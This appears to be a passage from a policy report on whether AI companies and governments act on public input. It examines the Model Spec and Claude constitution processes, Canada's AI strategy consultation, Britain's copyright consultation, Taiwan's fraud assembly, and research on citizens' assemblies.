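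In the same article, Siu announced a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for users, to begin in autumn 2025. Cohere, DoorDash, Oracle, PayPal, Meta and Microsoft were to take part. She does not name OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which build most of the strongest models. She hopes the forum will tell companies what users want from agents, build trust and eventually help the industry agree on standards.

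A company that restricts its own agent because a panel asked it to may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. The clear advantage of a shared forum is that a common standard would remove that fear. The drawback is that six companies can each wait for the others to respond. The forum could also achieve its goal of building trust without any company changing its agent, in which case it would have raised only perceived legitimacy.

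### What reached the rulebooks of 2026

In 2023 Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a policy brief on its public-input exercise, said that a few developers set the values of AI models, "with little opportunity for the public to weigh in". In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude. Landemore writes that a small company team drafted it after consulting Claude and a few outside experts, and that Claude's tens of millions of users had no part in it. By this account the 2023 exercise remained a pilot, as the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* had called it.

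The change of method has some justification. The earlier constitution was a list of short rules, which people can vote on one at a time. The new one focuses more on the character and judgement that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and voting on separate sentences can't produce a coherent account of a character. But Anthropic could still ask a panel to settle particular disputed points, such as when Claude should refuse a user for the sake of someone else.

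Anthropic still seeks people's views. Landemore describes how in 2025 it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users, in 159 countries and 70 languages, how they use AI and what they hope it will do. The sample is large, but it consists of customers who chose to answer, and the company did not ask them to make a decision.

OpenAI has remained more open to public input. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) states that OpenAI has made many changes to the Spec because of public feedback, including "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs", but does not list the changes. Any employee may propose an amendment, and staff from across the company approve the final text.

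On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now act in situations their instructions do not cover, so they need to understand what people value. This is a good engineering reason, but not something a panel asked for. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own description, the company writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models to respect them, while developers and users direct the models within those boundaries. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI also invited comments on the values and said they would help improve the document.

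The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found the order of authority essentially unchanged, with the Spec still the only source of the top-level rules, which neither developers nor users can override. The update did remove whole passages asking the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI treated these as matters of style, but Mowshowitz thinks they were not stylistic at all. Ordinary people could easily have had a view on that question.

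### Why the companies keep the final say

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's 2023 exercise and Meta's forums at level 1 of their Democracy Levels. Their definitions suggest the other placements below.

| Exercise | Role of the public | Change traced to it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | Research trial: people wrote the principles for an unreleased model | One principle in a released model | 1 |
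| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants, 2023–24 | Research trial: ten teams tested methods | None in a product | 0 |
| Meta's forums on generative AI, 2023–24 | Consultation after discussion | None | 1 |
| OpenAI's Model Spec survey, 2025 | Consultation by ranking sample answers | Clearer wording on political content | 1 |
| Stanford's forum on agents, announced 2025 | Consultation for several companies | None | 1 at most |
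| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | None | None | 0 |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 | Open invitation to comment | None | 0, or 1 if comments lead to changes |

No company gave the public a binding role in any of these exercises. OpenAI has been the most open about its reasons. Its staff weighed the survey results against risks participants could not see, such as mass manipulation, and practical questions, such as whether a model can reliably tell what a user intends. The participants had judged single answers without weighing principles against each other, and they were a small group selected partly for their English. Huang and colleagues were also careful not to claim that their 1,002 participants expressed the will of the American public.

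These are good reasons not to obey a quick survey, but weaker reasons never to give up control, because most of them describe faults in exercises the companies designed. If participants did not consider trade-offs, a company can explain them, as the organisers of the British juries on medical AI did. Information about misuse is harder to share, but a company could brief a panel on the general pattern without giving details that would help people misuse the system. A company might fairly add that it, unlike a panel, is legally liable for what its products do.

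According to OpenAI's report, proposed changes were less likely to succeed the higher they stood in the Spec's order of authority. The lower levels contain defaults, such as tone, which users can change by asking. The public was therefore more likely to influence settings that users could already adjust than rules that only the company can change. All these exercises dealt with how a product should behave once people were using it. Huang and colleagues concede that they left out decisions about how a company is run, and worry that their method could distract from those decisions.

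Level 2 would have required OpenAI to publish its grounds for vetoing amendments before the survey, for instance that an amendment would make it easier to manipulate voters, and then to adopt every amendment those grounds did not exclude. The company would still have refused tailored political messages. On erotica, it would have had to state in advance which safeguards it was waiting for, so outsiders could have checked in October 2025 whether those safeguards were in place.

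## Whether governments act on what the public says about AI

Governments have more practice than AI companies at asking for the public's views, and some have a legal duty to consider the answers. It is harder to find out what they do with those answers. As with the companies, when a policy matches an earlier public request, the government may have adopted the request or may have already planned the policy. The finished policy looks the same either way, so the best evidence is what the government said it wanted before it asked. Governments also neglect some requests altogether.

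### Comments in Australia, Colombia and the United States

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, followed three calls for comment on AI from the invitation to the final document. Australia's industry department asked how to support responsible AI. Colombia's science ministry asked about a draft roadmap for ethical AI. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked about open model weights, the files that let anyone who downloads them run a model.

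| Country | Open for | Responses | Largest groups | What the government reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2023 | Two months | 510, of which it published 447 | Individuals 36%, firms 24% | A response linking some comments to measures |
| United States, 2024 | Five weeks | 326 | Individuals 74%, firms 9% | That it had listened |
| Colombia, 2024 | Nine days | 73 | Academics 58%, private sector 25% | That comments had improved the roadmap |

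Aaronson and Moreno stress that far less than 1% of each population took part, but who responded matters more. Colombia's respondents included one person classed simply as an individual and three civil society organisations. The ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent complained of trouble finding it. The American notice was easy to find but contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few.

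Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. It kept the draft's structure and content, with no marked changes. The ministry told Moreno by email that its staff had analysed the comments and added the relevant ones. Six days was enough time for small edits but hardly enough to reconsider the plan, so this looks like neglect.

The American case is more ambiguous. Anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models, and in July 2024 the NTIA advised against restricting them for the time being. But some large companies wanted the same thing, and the agency's report did not show how the comments had influenced it, so they may not have been the reason for its advice.

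Australia did the most. Besides taking written submissions, it held a virtual town hall and eleven roundtables with 549 participants in total, though it did not say who they were. Its interim response, in January 2024, linked a new temporary expert group on AI safeguards to submissions from the software company Salesforce, an insurers' association and an anonymous individual, among others. Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless conclude that none of the three governments was responsive, because none really changed its policies. That seems a little harsh on Australia, which did set up a body that respondents had asked for. But the change was modest, and the group operated only until September 2024. The government might also have set it up anyway, because a scandal over Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for reclaiming welfare payments, was at its height during the consultation.

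Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that, on average across its member countries, only 32% of people think a government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

### Canada's thirty-day sprint

Aaronson and Moreno left Canada out because it did not publish the comments it received. Canada has since published almost everything from a much larger exercise, so readers can trace the input from the questions to the policy.

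In September 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced a 30-day "national sprint" to shape a new AI strategy. Anyone could answer an online survey in October, while a task force of experts consulted their own networks and wrote reports. Of the first 26 members, 12 worked for companies or investment firms, and another led an association of technology firms. Most of the rest came from universities and research bodies. One member, Natiea Vinson, led the First Nations Technology Council, but none represented a trade union. Only three members were assigned to advise on safety and public trust, and one of them was the chief AI officer of Cohere, Canada's leading developer of language models.

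Black academics wrote to the Canadian government to object that its AI strategy task force had no Black member, and the government then added a law student, Doyin Adeyemi, according to the legal scholar Scassa in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*. The task force eventually had 28 members.

The 26 questions in Canada's survey on its AI strategy were mostly about how to expand the industry. One read, "What supports would make our champions own the podium?" Three were about safe AI and public trust, and none was about whether Canada should slow the spread of AI in some areas. The campaign group OpenMedia complained in *Canada's Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest* that the government had asked almost nothing about harms.

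More than 160 civil society organisations and experts signed an open letter against the process, and Scassa reports that they said they would boycott the consultation. In January 2026 some of them opened a rival People's Consultation on AI. In *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026), ICLMG, a coalition that monitors civil liberties, promised nearly two months for submissions and guidance for neighbourhood groups that wanted to write one together. The rival consultation attracted 65 submissions, which the organisers sent to the prime minister and two other ministers on 30 March, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026).

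That is a small number beside the official total of more than 11,300 respondents, though a single submission may represent an organisation with many members. The boycott left some of the best-informed critics out of the official record, and the government was already drafting its strategy by the time their alternative finished. If they had taken part, the government could have counted their names as support for a process they thought unfair. The earlier worry about participation-washing therefore applies to both boycotting and taking part.

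### Four language models and 64,600 answers

*Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), released in February by the innovation ministry, ISED, describes the official responses. Individuals made up 83% of respondents. The ministry knew less about who they were. Only 1,860 people gave their sector, and 35% of these worked in technology. Among the 3,132 who gave their organisation's location, 7.6% were in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population.

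ISED used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort the respondents' roughly 64,600 answers into themes and sub-themes. Staff checked the results at several stages, and ISED says the system classified at least 90% of responses correctly. ISED used the same approach for the task force's 32 reports, and took some of the summary's wording directly from the models' output.

Critics' main objection to the summary was that it did not show how many people held each view. According to the summary, respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract talent. *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, published by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, pointed out that readers could not tell which respondents did so, or how many. The political scientist Attard-Frost added in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that ISED had not published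 its prompts, criteria or method of checking.

BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* then tried to supply the missing numbers by searching the published answers for keywords. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. Environmental harms came up in 27% and productivity in 21%, although the summary had given productivity a prominent place. Keyword counts are crude, because someone who writes "ethics" may be dismissing the subject, and some survey questions already contained words such as "ethically" and "risks". The counts are good evidence that concern about harm was common, but weaker evidence of an even split between benefits and harms.

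*An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) examined the other half of the exercise, the 32 expert reports. Geist, a law professor, had two commercial AI systems summarize the reports and compared the results with the government's summary. The experts had warned that Canada was failing to turn research into products, and some blamed slow procurement and funding decisions. The government's summary presented these warnings as a list of balanced priorities. Some experts wanted regulation quickly and others feared that broad rules would slow adoption, but the government's summary presented trust as a settled goal.

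Geist's comparison also relied on AI summaries, so it could not show by itself which version was more faithful. But a BetaKit reporter who read all 348 pages of the reports for *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* likewise found broad agreement about the problem and widely differing ideas about what to do.

Scassa found something similar in how the summary treated the public's answers. Its body records calls for "strict regulation" and penalties, but its conclusion refers to "regulatory clarity" and lists certification, audits and literacy programmes as the basis of trust. She calls this a convenient consensus around where the government was probably already heading. The softening was only partial, since the conclusion repeats the call for strict liability laws. Scassa also credits ISED for publishing the raw answers and the expert reports at once, which allowed her, Geist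 and BetaKit to check the summary.

Language models may not have caused the softening, since officials can also smooth over disagreements without them. The models let a ministry read 64,600 answers in weeks, which leaves it more time to act on them. But because the models had already sorted the answers, ISED could have counted how many people held each view and listed the main disagreements with little extra work.

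### What reached the strategy

The government published ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, subtitled *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. The minister, Evan Solomon, wrote in its introduction that the strategy "reflects their voices, their concerns, and their ambitions for our country". Readers can check that claim by comparing the published input with the strategy's text.

| Request | Who made it | What the strategy contains |
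|---|---|---|
| Large projects with a public aim | Task force members and some of the public | A programme of "AI missions", starting with $200 million for health |
| The government as an early customer for Canadian AI | Both | A promise to act as a "strategic anchor customer" |
| More publicly funded research chairs | A task force member | An increase from 130 to nearly 200 |
| Computing power under Canadian control | Both | A public supercomputer and new data centres |
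| Teaching people about AI | Both | Free basic training for everyone |
| Certification and independent audits | Both | A certification programme, but no duty to undergo an audit |
| Strict regulation of generative AI, with penalties | The public | New privacy and online safety laws, but no general AI law |
| "No-go areas" for high-risk AI | A task force member | Nothing |
| Consent and payment for creators | The public | $50 million to help creators use AI |
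| A cautious pace of adoption | The public | A target of 60% of businesses using AI by 2034, up from 12% |

Where the public and the experts agreed, the strategy usually included something they wanted, though much of that was probably coincidence. Canada had begun a $2 billion programme for computing power in 2024, and BetaKit noted that the official summary echoed what Solomon and the prime minister, Mark Carney, had advocated before the consultation started.

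The missions are more likely to have come from the task force. One member, the economist Ajay Agrawal, had proposed five "moonshots", each with one clear objective, and gave shorter health care waiting times as an example. Another member, Cari Covent, suggested national missions that included AI tools to cut hospital waits. The strategy's first mission is in health care and is meant to address emergency room waits, among other problems. It closely matches these proposals, but nobody has published the drafts that would show whether officials had the idea first.

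The public had less success with requests that would have limited companies. Respondents wanted AI systems to use creators' work only with consent and fair payment, but the strategy offers creators help with using AI "on their own terms". Respondents also worried about job losses. The strategy promises training and friendlier workplace AI, but unions faulted it for lacking measures to help workers whose jobs are under threat, according to CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups*, a reposted news report.

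The government may have had good reasons for rejecting requests. Some experts warned that broad regulation would hurt Canadian firms and cover technology that Canada does not control, and the self-selected respondents had no special right to overrule them. But the strategy does not list the rejected requests or explain the decisions, so a respondent who asked for penalties cannot tell whether officials considered and rejected her argument or saw only the theme a model had assigned it to.

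A Cohere model helped to summarise the answers, the company's chief AI officer advised on public trust, and the strategy names Cohere as a national champion whose technology Canada will help to export. These overlapping roles show how small the group shaping the strategy was, but they fall well short of the test for regulatory capture, since a government that wants a domestic AI industry has an obvious reason to favour its leading firm.

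### The new National Council

On 2 October 2026 Carney appointed a National Council on Artificial Intelligence to advise on how the strategy should develop. Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names 13 members, including Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, and Gillian Hadfield, whose work with Jack Clark helped inspire Ball's proposal for private regulators. Many of the others come from finance and technology. BetaKit's *Federal government launches new national AI council* lists the head of the national pension fund's investment arm, a venture capitalist, a McKinsey adviser, a former bank chief and a co-founder of the internet company Cloudflare. Agrawal and Patrick Pichette had served on the task force.

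AI by All's open letter, *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, objected that no council member clearly represented civil society and that the announcement mentioned no dedicated seats for Indigenous peoples, labour, disabled people or young people. It asked for permanent representation and for Indigenous participation to be designed separately with Indigenous governments. It also argued that the council lacked people who study mental health, the environment and inequality.

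The right-leaning news site Western Standard raised a different complaint. Its article *Carney names former adviser, Liberal strategist to AI council* questioned whether the advice would be independent, since one member, Senator Thomas Pitfield, had been Carney's principal secretary and a digital strategist for the Liberal Party. Carney's office says that Carney will help set the council's agenda (Karadeglija, 2026, *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'*).

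The government can reply that the council only advises and that ministers, who answer to Parliament, still decide. Karadeglija also reports that a separate council on AI and labour first met three days after the announcement and that another covers AI and culture, so unions and artists do have somewhere to raise their concerns. Yet the council with the prime minister's attention has a mandate that covers adoption, investment, safety and democracy, and a union that wants slower adoption would need to be heard there. If the government meant the consultation to show it whose views it had been missing, the council's membership suggests that it did not use the results that way.

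### Britain drops its preferred option

In December 2024 the British government opened a consultation on whether AI developers may train models on copyrighted work. It set out four options and stated its preference, which makes the result easier to interpret. Under the preferred option, developers could use any work they had lawful access to unless the owner had opted out. Most creators understood existing law to require developers to ask first.

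More than 11,500 responses arrived by the end of February 2025. Of those who used the online form, 88% wanted the law to require a licence in every case, and 3% backed the government's option. Musicians, writers and photographers had campaigned hard for responses, newspapers had run a joint campaign on their front pages, and more than a thousand musicians had released an album of recordings of empty studios, so the respondents were not a representative sample of the public.

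The campaign also reached Parliament, where a bill on the use of data was already going through. The House of Lords repeatedly voted to add a duty on AI developers to disclose which works they had used. The government removed the duty each time but agreed to publish a report and an economic assessment. In the report, published in March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option and put off changing the law.

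This is the clearest case of a government moving away from a stated position after hearing the public's objections. The consultation was probably not enough by itself, because ministers had received thousands of hostile responses by February 2025 and were still resisting the Lords months later. The votes in the Lords and the publicity from famous musicians seem to have made the option too politically difficult to defend. The creators stopped the proposal but did not get the compulsory licences that 88% had asked for, and a developer who trained a model in another country still faced no new British duty.

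### Taiwan's assembly on online fraud

Taiwan is the strongest case for deliberation. In early 2024 scammers were running social media adverts that used AI-made images of well-known people, such as Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, to sell fake investments. The digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, inviting people to discuss online fraud and the reliability of information. It then drew about 450 people from the volunteers to match the population.

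Participants met online for a day in March 2024, in groups of about ten, using Stanford University software that managed the speaking turns. They favoured making online platforms verify who was behind an advert and holding a platform responsible for victims' losses if it ran unverified adverts. They also supported slowing internet traffic to foreign platforms that refused to follow the rules.

The cabinet approved an anti-fraud bill in May, and the legislature passed it in July. The law requires large platforms to verify and disclose who pays for adverts and to remove fraudulent ones promptly. A platform that fails to do so can share liability for victims' losses, and officials can restrict access to services in serious cases. The law is close to what the participants wanted, and it passed within four months.

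The speed is also a reason for doubt, because a ministry seldom finishes a complex bill from scratch in seven weeks. Taiwan had been running a national anti-fraud programme since 2022, and in 2023 had made platforms liable for some fraudulent investment adverts. The main direction was therefore already set, and the assembly cannot have originated most of it.

The assembly may still have mattered in a narrower way. Taiwan's government had shelved a broader bill on online platforms in 2022 after critics called it a threat to free speech. The assembly's support for tough measures against scams gave ministers evidence that people would not see this law the same way, and could help them resist platforms that said users would object. To test that explanation, researchers would need to check whether a version of the bill from before March 2024 already included the assembly's ideas about advertisers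 and slowing traffic.

### Belgium's panel on AI

Belgium held a panel in the same months, but it achieved far less. Belgium had the rotating presidency of the EU's Council, the body of national ministers, in the first half of 2024. The panel brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends between February and April to discuss what they wanted from AI in Europe. They produced a broad vision for the EU's policy on AI and presented it to the government.

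By then the EU had made its main decision. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March, while the panel was still meeting, and national governments had already agreed on the text. The members could still have influenced how the Act would work in practice, but what they wrote was about Europe's general approach, and no later law or budget can be traced to it. Belgium could not have promised much more, because a presidency lasts six months and cannot bind the other member states.

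Neglect is perhaps too strong a word, since nobody rejected the panel's recommendations, but the panel was not tied to any decision. The Swiss members who proposed a federal AI office in 2025 had the same difficulty, because universities had convened them and no ministry had promised to respond.

### What the successes share

Taiwan's ministry wanted advice it could use because it faced a problem that angered voters, was preparing a bill, and had a minister who had spent years promoting public participation. Canada also wanted advice, but mostly on how to grow an industry, and that seems to be the advice it followed. A government's interest in advice therefore helps the public only when the government asks a question the public would also have chosen.

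Narrow questions in Britain and Taiwan made it easier to check whether the government had acted on the answers. Respondents could tell whether the British government had dropped the option it had proposed, and scam victims in Taiwan could check whether the law made platforms liable. Canada asked 26 questions across eight themes, which gave officials enough material to support almost any strategy. Belgium's open question produced a vision that people could agree with without acting on it.

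Organised pressure changed the outcome in Britain, but Canada shows that campaigners also need an opportunity to influence the decision. More than 160 signatories objected to the Canadian process, and the government still kept its deadline for public input. Unlike the British campaigners, the Canadian signatories had no bill before Parliament to amend, and they had fewer celebrity supporters.

These are only a few cases, and one of them may be largely coincidence. They are also awkward for supporters of choosing citizens by lottery, because the clearest reversal followed a campaign by British musicians, who had a strong financial interest in the result and did not represent the public. A citizens' assembly on copyright might have given more weight to researchers or small AI firms, but it would probably have had less power to make ministers back down.

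Ireland's parliamentary committee on AI called for a citizens' assembly on AI in 2025 and again in 2026, but the government has not yet convened one. If it does, asking members to discuss AI in general would risk repeating Belgium's experience. Members would have a better chance of influencing policy if they were asked about one decision that ministers still have to make, especially if ministers published their initial preference before the first session.

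## What citizens' assemblies on other subjects have changed

Supporters of citizens' assemblies often point to Ireland, where an assembly came before the 2018 vote to legalise abortion. Panels on AI are few and recent, so the longer record on subjects such as abortion, climate and town budgets is better evidence of what assemblies change. By 2023 the OECD had collected 733 examples of assemblies and other mini-publics from 34 countries (*Innovative public participation*). Researchers have studied whether these exercises change policy and, more recently, whether they make non-participants more willing to accept a decision.

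### Why a count of adopted recommendations misleads

The simplest way to measure an assembly's influence is to count the recommendations that the government adopts. Suppose a government adopts 15 of an assembly's 20 recommendations, but had already planned 12 of those 15. The adoption rate is 75%, but the government adopted only three of the eight ideas that were new to it, or 38%. Outsiders can usually find out how many recommendations were made and adopted, but not how many were already planned, because governments seldom publish their plans before an assembly meets.

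Counting adopted recommendations can also miss some of an assembly's influence. Even if the government adopts none of them, an assembly may change public debate, reassure a nervous minister, or teach officials to work differently. Jacquet and Van der Does (2020), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, reviewed 131 publications on how mini-publics affect policy and sorted the effects into three kinds. Congruence means that policy matches the recommendations. Consideration means that politicians, officials or the media take the mini-public's work into account. Structural change means that the mini-public alters the lasting rules or habits by which a government makes policy. Congruence was covered in 105 of the publications and consideration in 128, but structural change in only 16.

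Two Canadian cases in the review show that counting adopted recommendations can misjudge the influence of citizen deliberation. After a deliberative poll on energy, policy matched what the participants had recommended, but a closer study by Johnson found that the decision came from bargaining among politicians and interest groups, with very little influence from the poll. Citizens' juries on transplanting animal organs into people had no visible effect on policy, but researchers who interviewed officials a decade later found that the health service had become more favourable to such juries and had written standard procedures for involving the public.

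Jacquet and Van der Does suggest that researchers trace the steps from a panel's report to the final decision and look for evidence that each led to the next. This takes much longer than counting, which probably explains why the best-known figures are still counts.

### What the OECD's figures cover

The most widely quoted figures come from Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who had implementation data for 55 exercises. Authorities implemented more than half of the recommendations in 76% of these exercises, all of the recommendations in 36%, and none in 11% (six exercises).

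The 55 cases are less than a fifth of the 289 in the collection at the time. Authorities that have acted on their citizens' advice have more reason to publicise the outcome than those that have not, so the missing cases may well look worse. The collection also started from promising cases. Chwalisz explains in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* that an exercise qualified only if a public authority had initiated it and agreed to respond to the recommendations or act on them. The Swiss assembly on AI, which universities convened, would not have qualified. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė call for more research on whether authorities "cherrypick" proposals that cost little or suit their existing plans.

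A practitioner's summary of a later OECD update, *What are the hard conversations happening around the world?*, gives a similar figure, with authorities accepting at least half of the recommendations in about two-thirds of cases. But a government can accept a recommendation and never carry it out.

It is even harder to show that recommendations improved anything. In 2014 a jury of 47 South Australians proposed ways to make roads safer, and Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė credit its proposals with helping to cut fatal and serious injuries by 28% from their 2012 peak. But that peak came two years before the jury met, and figures often fall after a peak even without intervention.

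Melbourne is a more convincing case. In 2014 the city asked 43 randomly selected people to advise on a ten-year financial plan worth 5 billion Australian dollars. The council accepted 10 of their 11 recommendations, printed all 11 in the citizens' own words, and explained its decision on each. Residents could therefore check how the council had responded, but they couldn't tell what it would have decided without the panel.

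### Which proposals survive

Font, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Cherry-picking participation*, looked for a pattern in which citizen proposals authorities carry out. They followed 571 proposals from 39 local exercises that Spanish towns and cities held between 2007 and 2011. Most of the exercises were participatory budgets, strategic plans or advisory councils whose members were not chosen by lot. The researchers traced each proposal through official documents, press reports and 162 interviews. Authorities had implemented 35% in full and about 31% in part or in a changed form, and had rejected or abandoned about a third.

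Font and colleagues then estimated how a proposal's features affected its chances, allowing for the other features they had measured.

| Feature | Chance of full implementation with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| The governing party and the responsible officials both fully supported the proposal | 46% | 17% |
| The proposal challenged existing practice | 26% | 42% |
| The proposal came from participatory budgeting | 51% | 30% |

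Cheap proposals and those with outside funding were also more likely to be carried out. The town's size, wealth and previous experience of public participation made no detectable difference. Font and colleagues conclude that authorities listened selectively, and that they would probably have carried out many of the successful proposals without any public demand.

These estimates have weaknesses. Whether a proposal had challenged existing practice was mostly judged by interviewees at least three years after the event, when an idea that the town had since adopted may have seemed less radical. The figures may also be too favourable, as Font and colleagues admit, because the worst-run exercises left no records and much of the information came from local officials.

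Even among proposals that lacked full support from politicians and officials, authorities fully implemented an estimated 17%. Participatory budgeting also did well because officials have fewer chances to drop a proposal later. The council sets the money aside beforehand, and some participants often monitor how it is spent.

### Ireland in 2018 and 2024

From 2016 to 2017, the 99 randomly selected members of Ireland's citizens' assembly considered the Eighth Amendment, a clause in the constitution that banned abortion in almost all circumstances. The public sent in about 13,000 submissions, and the organisers gave the members a random sample of 300. In April 2017, 64% of the members who voted on the question favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, at least in early pregnancy. A parliamentary committee then recommended allowing this up to 12 weeks, and in May 2018 voters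 repealed the amendment by 66% to 34%.

Campaigners had sought repeal of the amendment for years before the assembly met, especially after the death in 2012 of Savita Halappanavar, whom doctors had refused an abortion during a miscarriage. Polls already showed that most people wanted a less strict law, but many politicians expected voters to accept abortion only in cases such as rape or a fatal foetal condition. The assembly showed that ordinary people who had studied the question might go further, and it gave parliament a specific proposal to work from. Ireland might still have repealed the amendment without the assembly, but perhaps later and followed by a narrower law.

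Unlike most panels, this one was well known. The organisers streamed its meetings online and the public broadcaster covered them extensively. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė report an exit poll of 3,779 voters in which 66% had heard of the assembly. They also report that 70% knew its members were ordinary people chosen at random and 76% knew that experts had advised them, though these must be shares of those who had heard of it. The poll shows that the assembly reached the public, but not that it changed anyone's vote.

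In March 2024 the government held two referendums on subjects that a later assembly, on gender equality, had considered. One would have extended the constitution's protection of the family beyond marriage. The other would have replaced an old passage about a woman's duties in the home with one about care within families. About 68% of voters rejected the first proposal, and about 74% rejected the second.

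The assembly had asked for a clause obliging the state to take reasonable measures to support care, including care outside the home. The government's text committed the state only to "strive" to support care within families, and some carers and disability campaigners opposed it as too weak. Voters therefore never voted on the assembly's own proposal. The result still shows that an assembly's involvement is not enough to win a referendum, particularly when the government has rewritten its proposal.

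The way a government sets up a referendum can also decide the result. In 2005 almost 58% of voters in British Columbia, Canada, backed an assembly's plan for a new electoral system, but the provincial government had required 60%.

### France's 149 proposals

In 2019 President Macron asked 150 randomly selected people how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. He made an unusually strong promise to pass their proposals on "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The Citizens' Convention on Climate produced 149 proposals in June 2020, and within days Macron accepted all but three. He rejected a lower motorway speed limit, a tax on dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution.

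The Convention succeeded with 98% of its proposals if success means having a proposal accepted. Ministers later said that the government was carrying out about a hundred of them, roughly two-thirds, in full or in part. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) cites the political scientist Courant, who reported that the government had rejected 53% and weakened or otherwise modified 37%, leaving about 15 proposals, or 10%, intact. The Convention's members met again in February 2021 to judge the government's response and gave it an average mark of about three out of ten.

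These counts differ mainly in how they treat modified proposals. The Convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The 2021 climate law banned them only where the train took less than two and a half hours. A minister could fairly count the proposal as acted on, while a Convention member could fairly object that the government had removed most of its effect.

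The flight ban also shows that counting adopted proposals can overstate an assembly's influence. In spring 2020, before the Convention had reported, the government made Air France accept a similar limit of two and a half hours as a condition of its pandemic rescue. The Convention probably helped extend that condition to all airlines by law, but it did not give the government the idea. A count also gives a minor change in labelling the same weight as a duty to renovate millions of homes.

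Macron's "without filter" promise gave members and journalists a standard by which to judge him, and the dispute over it lasted more than a year. A government that promises only to listen avoids that embarrassment. Macron's government still convened another assembly in 2022, on the end of life. This is some evidence of structural change, as is the OECD's report that the number of permanent or recurring panels in its member countries rose from 22 in 2020 to 41 in 2023, most of them local or regional.

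### Whether people outside the room accept the result

An assembly can also make a decision easier to accept for people who lose by it. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent. To test whether assemblies have this effect, Germann and colleagues asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the state should pay everyone a basic income of €200 a week, financed by higher taxes and replacing most other benefits. Each person then read a fictional account in which the country decided the opposite of what they wanted.

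The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the account. A third read that no citizens' assembly took part, a third that an assembly had agreed with them but the final decision went against its recommendation, and a third that an assembly had recommended the outcome they disliked. Half of all participants read that parliament made the final decision, and half that voters made it in a referendum. Participants then rated, from 0 to 10, how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision. When parliament decided without an assembly, the average ratings were about 4.8 for fairness and 5.6 for acceptance.

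| Change to the process | Effect on perceived fairness | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| An assembly took part and the decision followed its advice | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| An assembly took part and the decision went against its advice | +0.45 | +0.14, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Voters decided in a referendum instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

People were somewhat more willing to accept a decision that went against them when an assembly had also opposed their position. Assemblies raised perceived fairness by about 37% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers varied) and acceptance by 22% of one. When the authorities ignored the assembly, about half of the gain in perceived fairness remained, but the gain in acceptance almost disappeared. A referendum had a larger effect than an assembly in either case. Most of the effect of assemblies came from people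 with little trust in politicians, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that assemblies can reach the disaffected.

The experiment took place in a favourable setting. Germann and colleagues chose Ireland because most voters there already knew what a citizens' assembly was. Their sample underrepresented people with little education, little interest in politics or right-wing views. Participants also read about the assembly moments before rating the process, but in real life many would never have heard of it.

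Germann and colleagues found no sign that ignoring an assembly did more harm than never holding one. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2023) did find such a backlash in an online experiment with about 3,100 people in Belgium. Compared with an ordinary decision, a panel raised political support when the government adopted all of its recommendations and lowered support when the government adopted none. Germann combines the two results in a later article, *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs*, and concludes that the gains can vanish or even reverse. The experiments differed in country and in what they measured. People may consider a decision reasonably fair and still think less of the politicians who ignored the panel.

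Germann also notes that most such experiments describe a somewhat idealised panel. Non-experimental evidence is also limited. Van der Does and Jacquet's *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy* reviewed 60 studies, published between 1999 and 2018, on longer-term effects on members and effects on people who did not take part. It found the evidence for most of these effects tentative.

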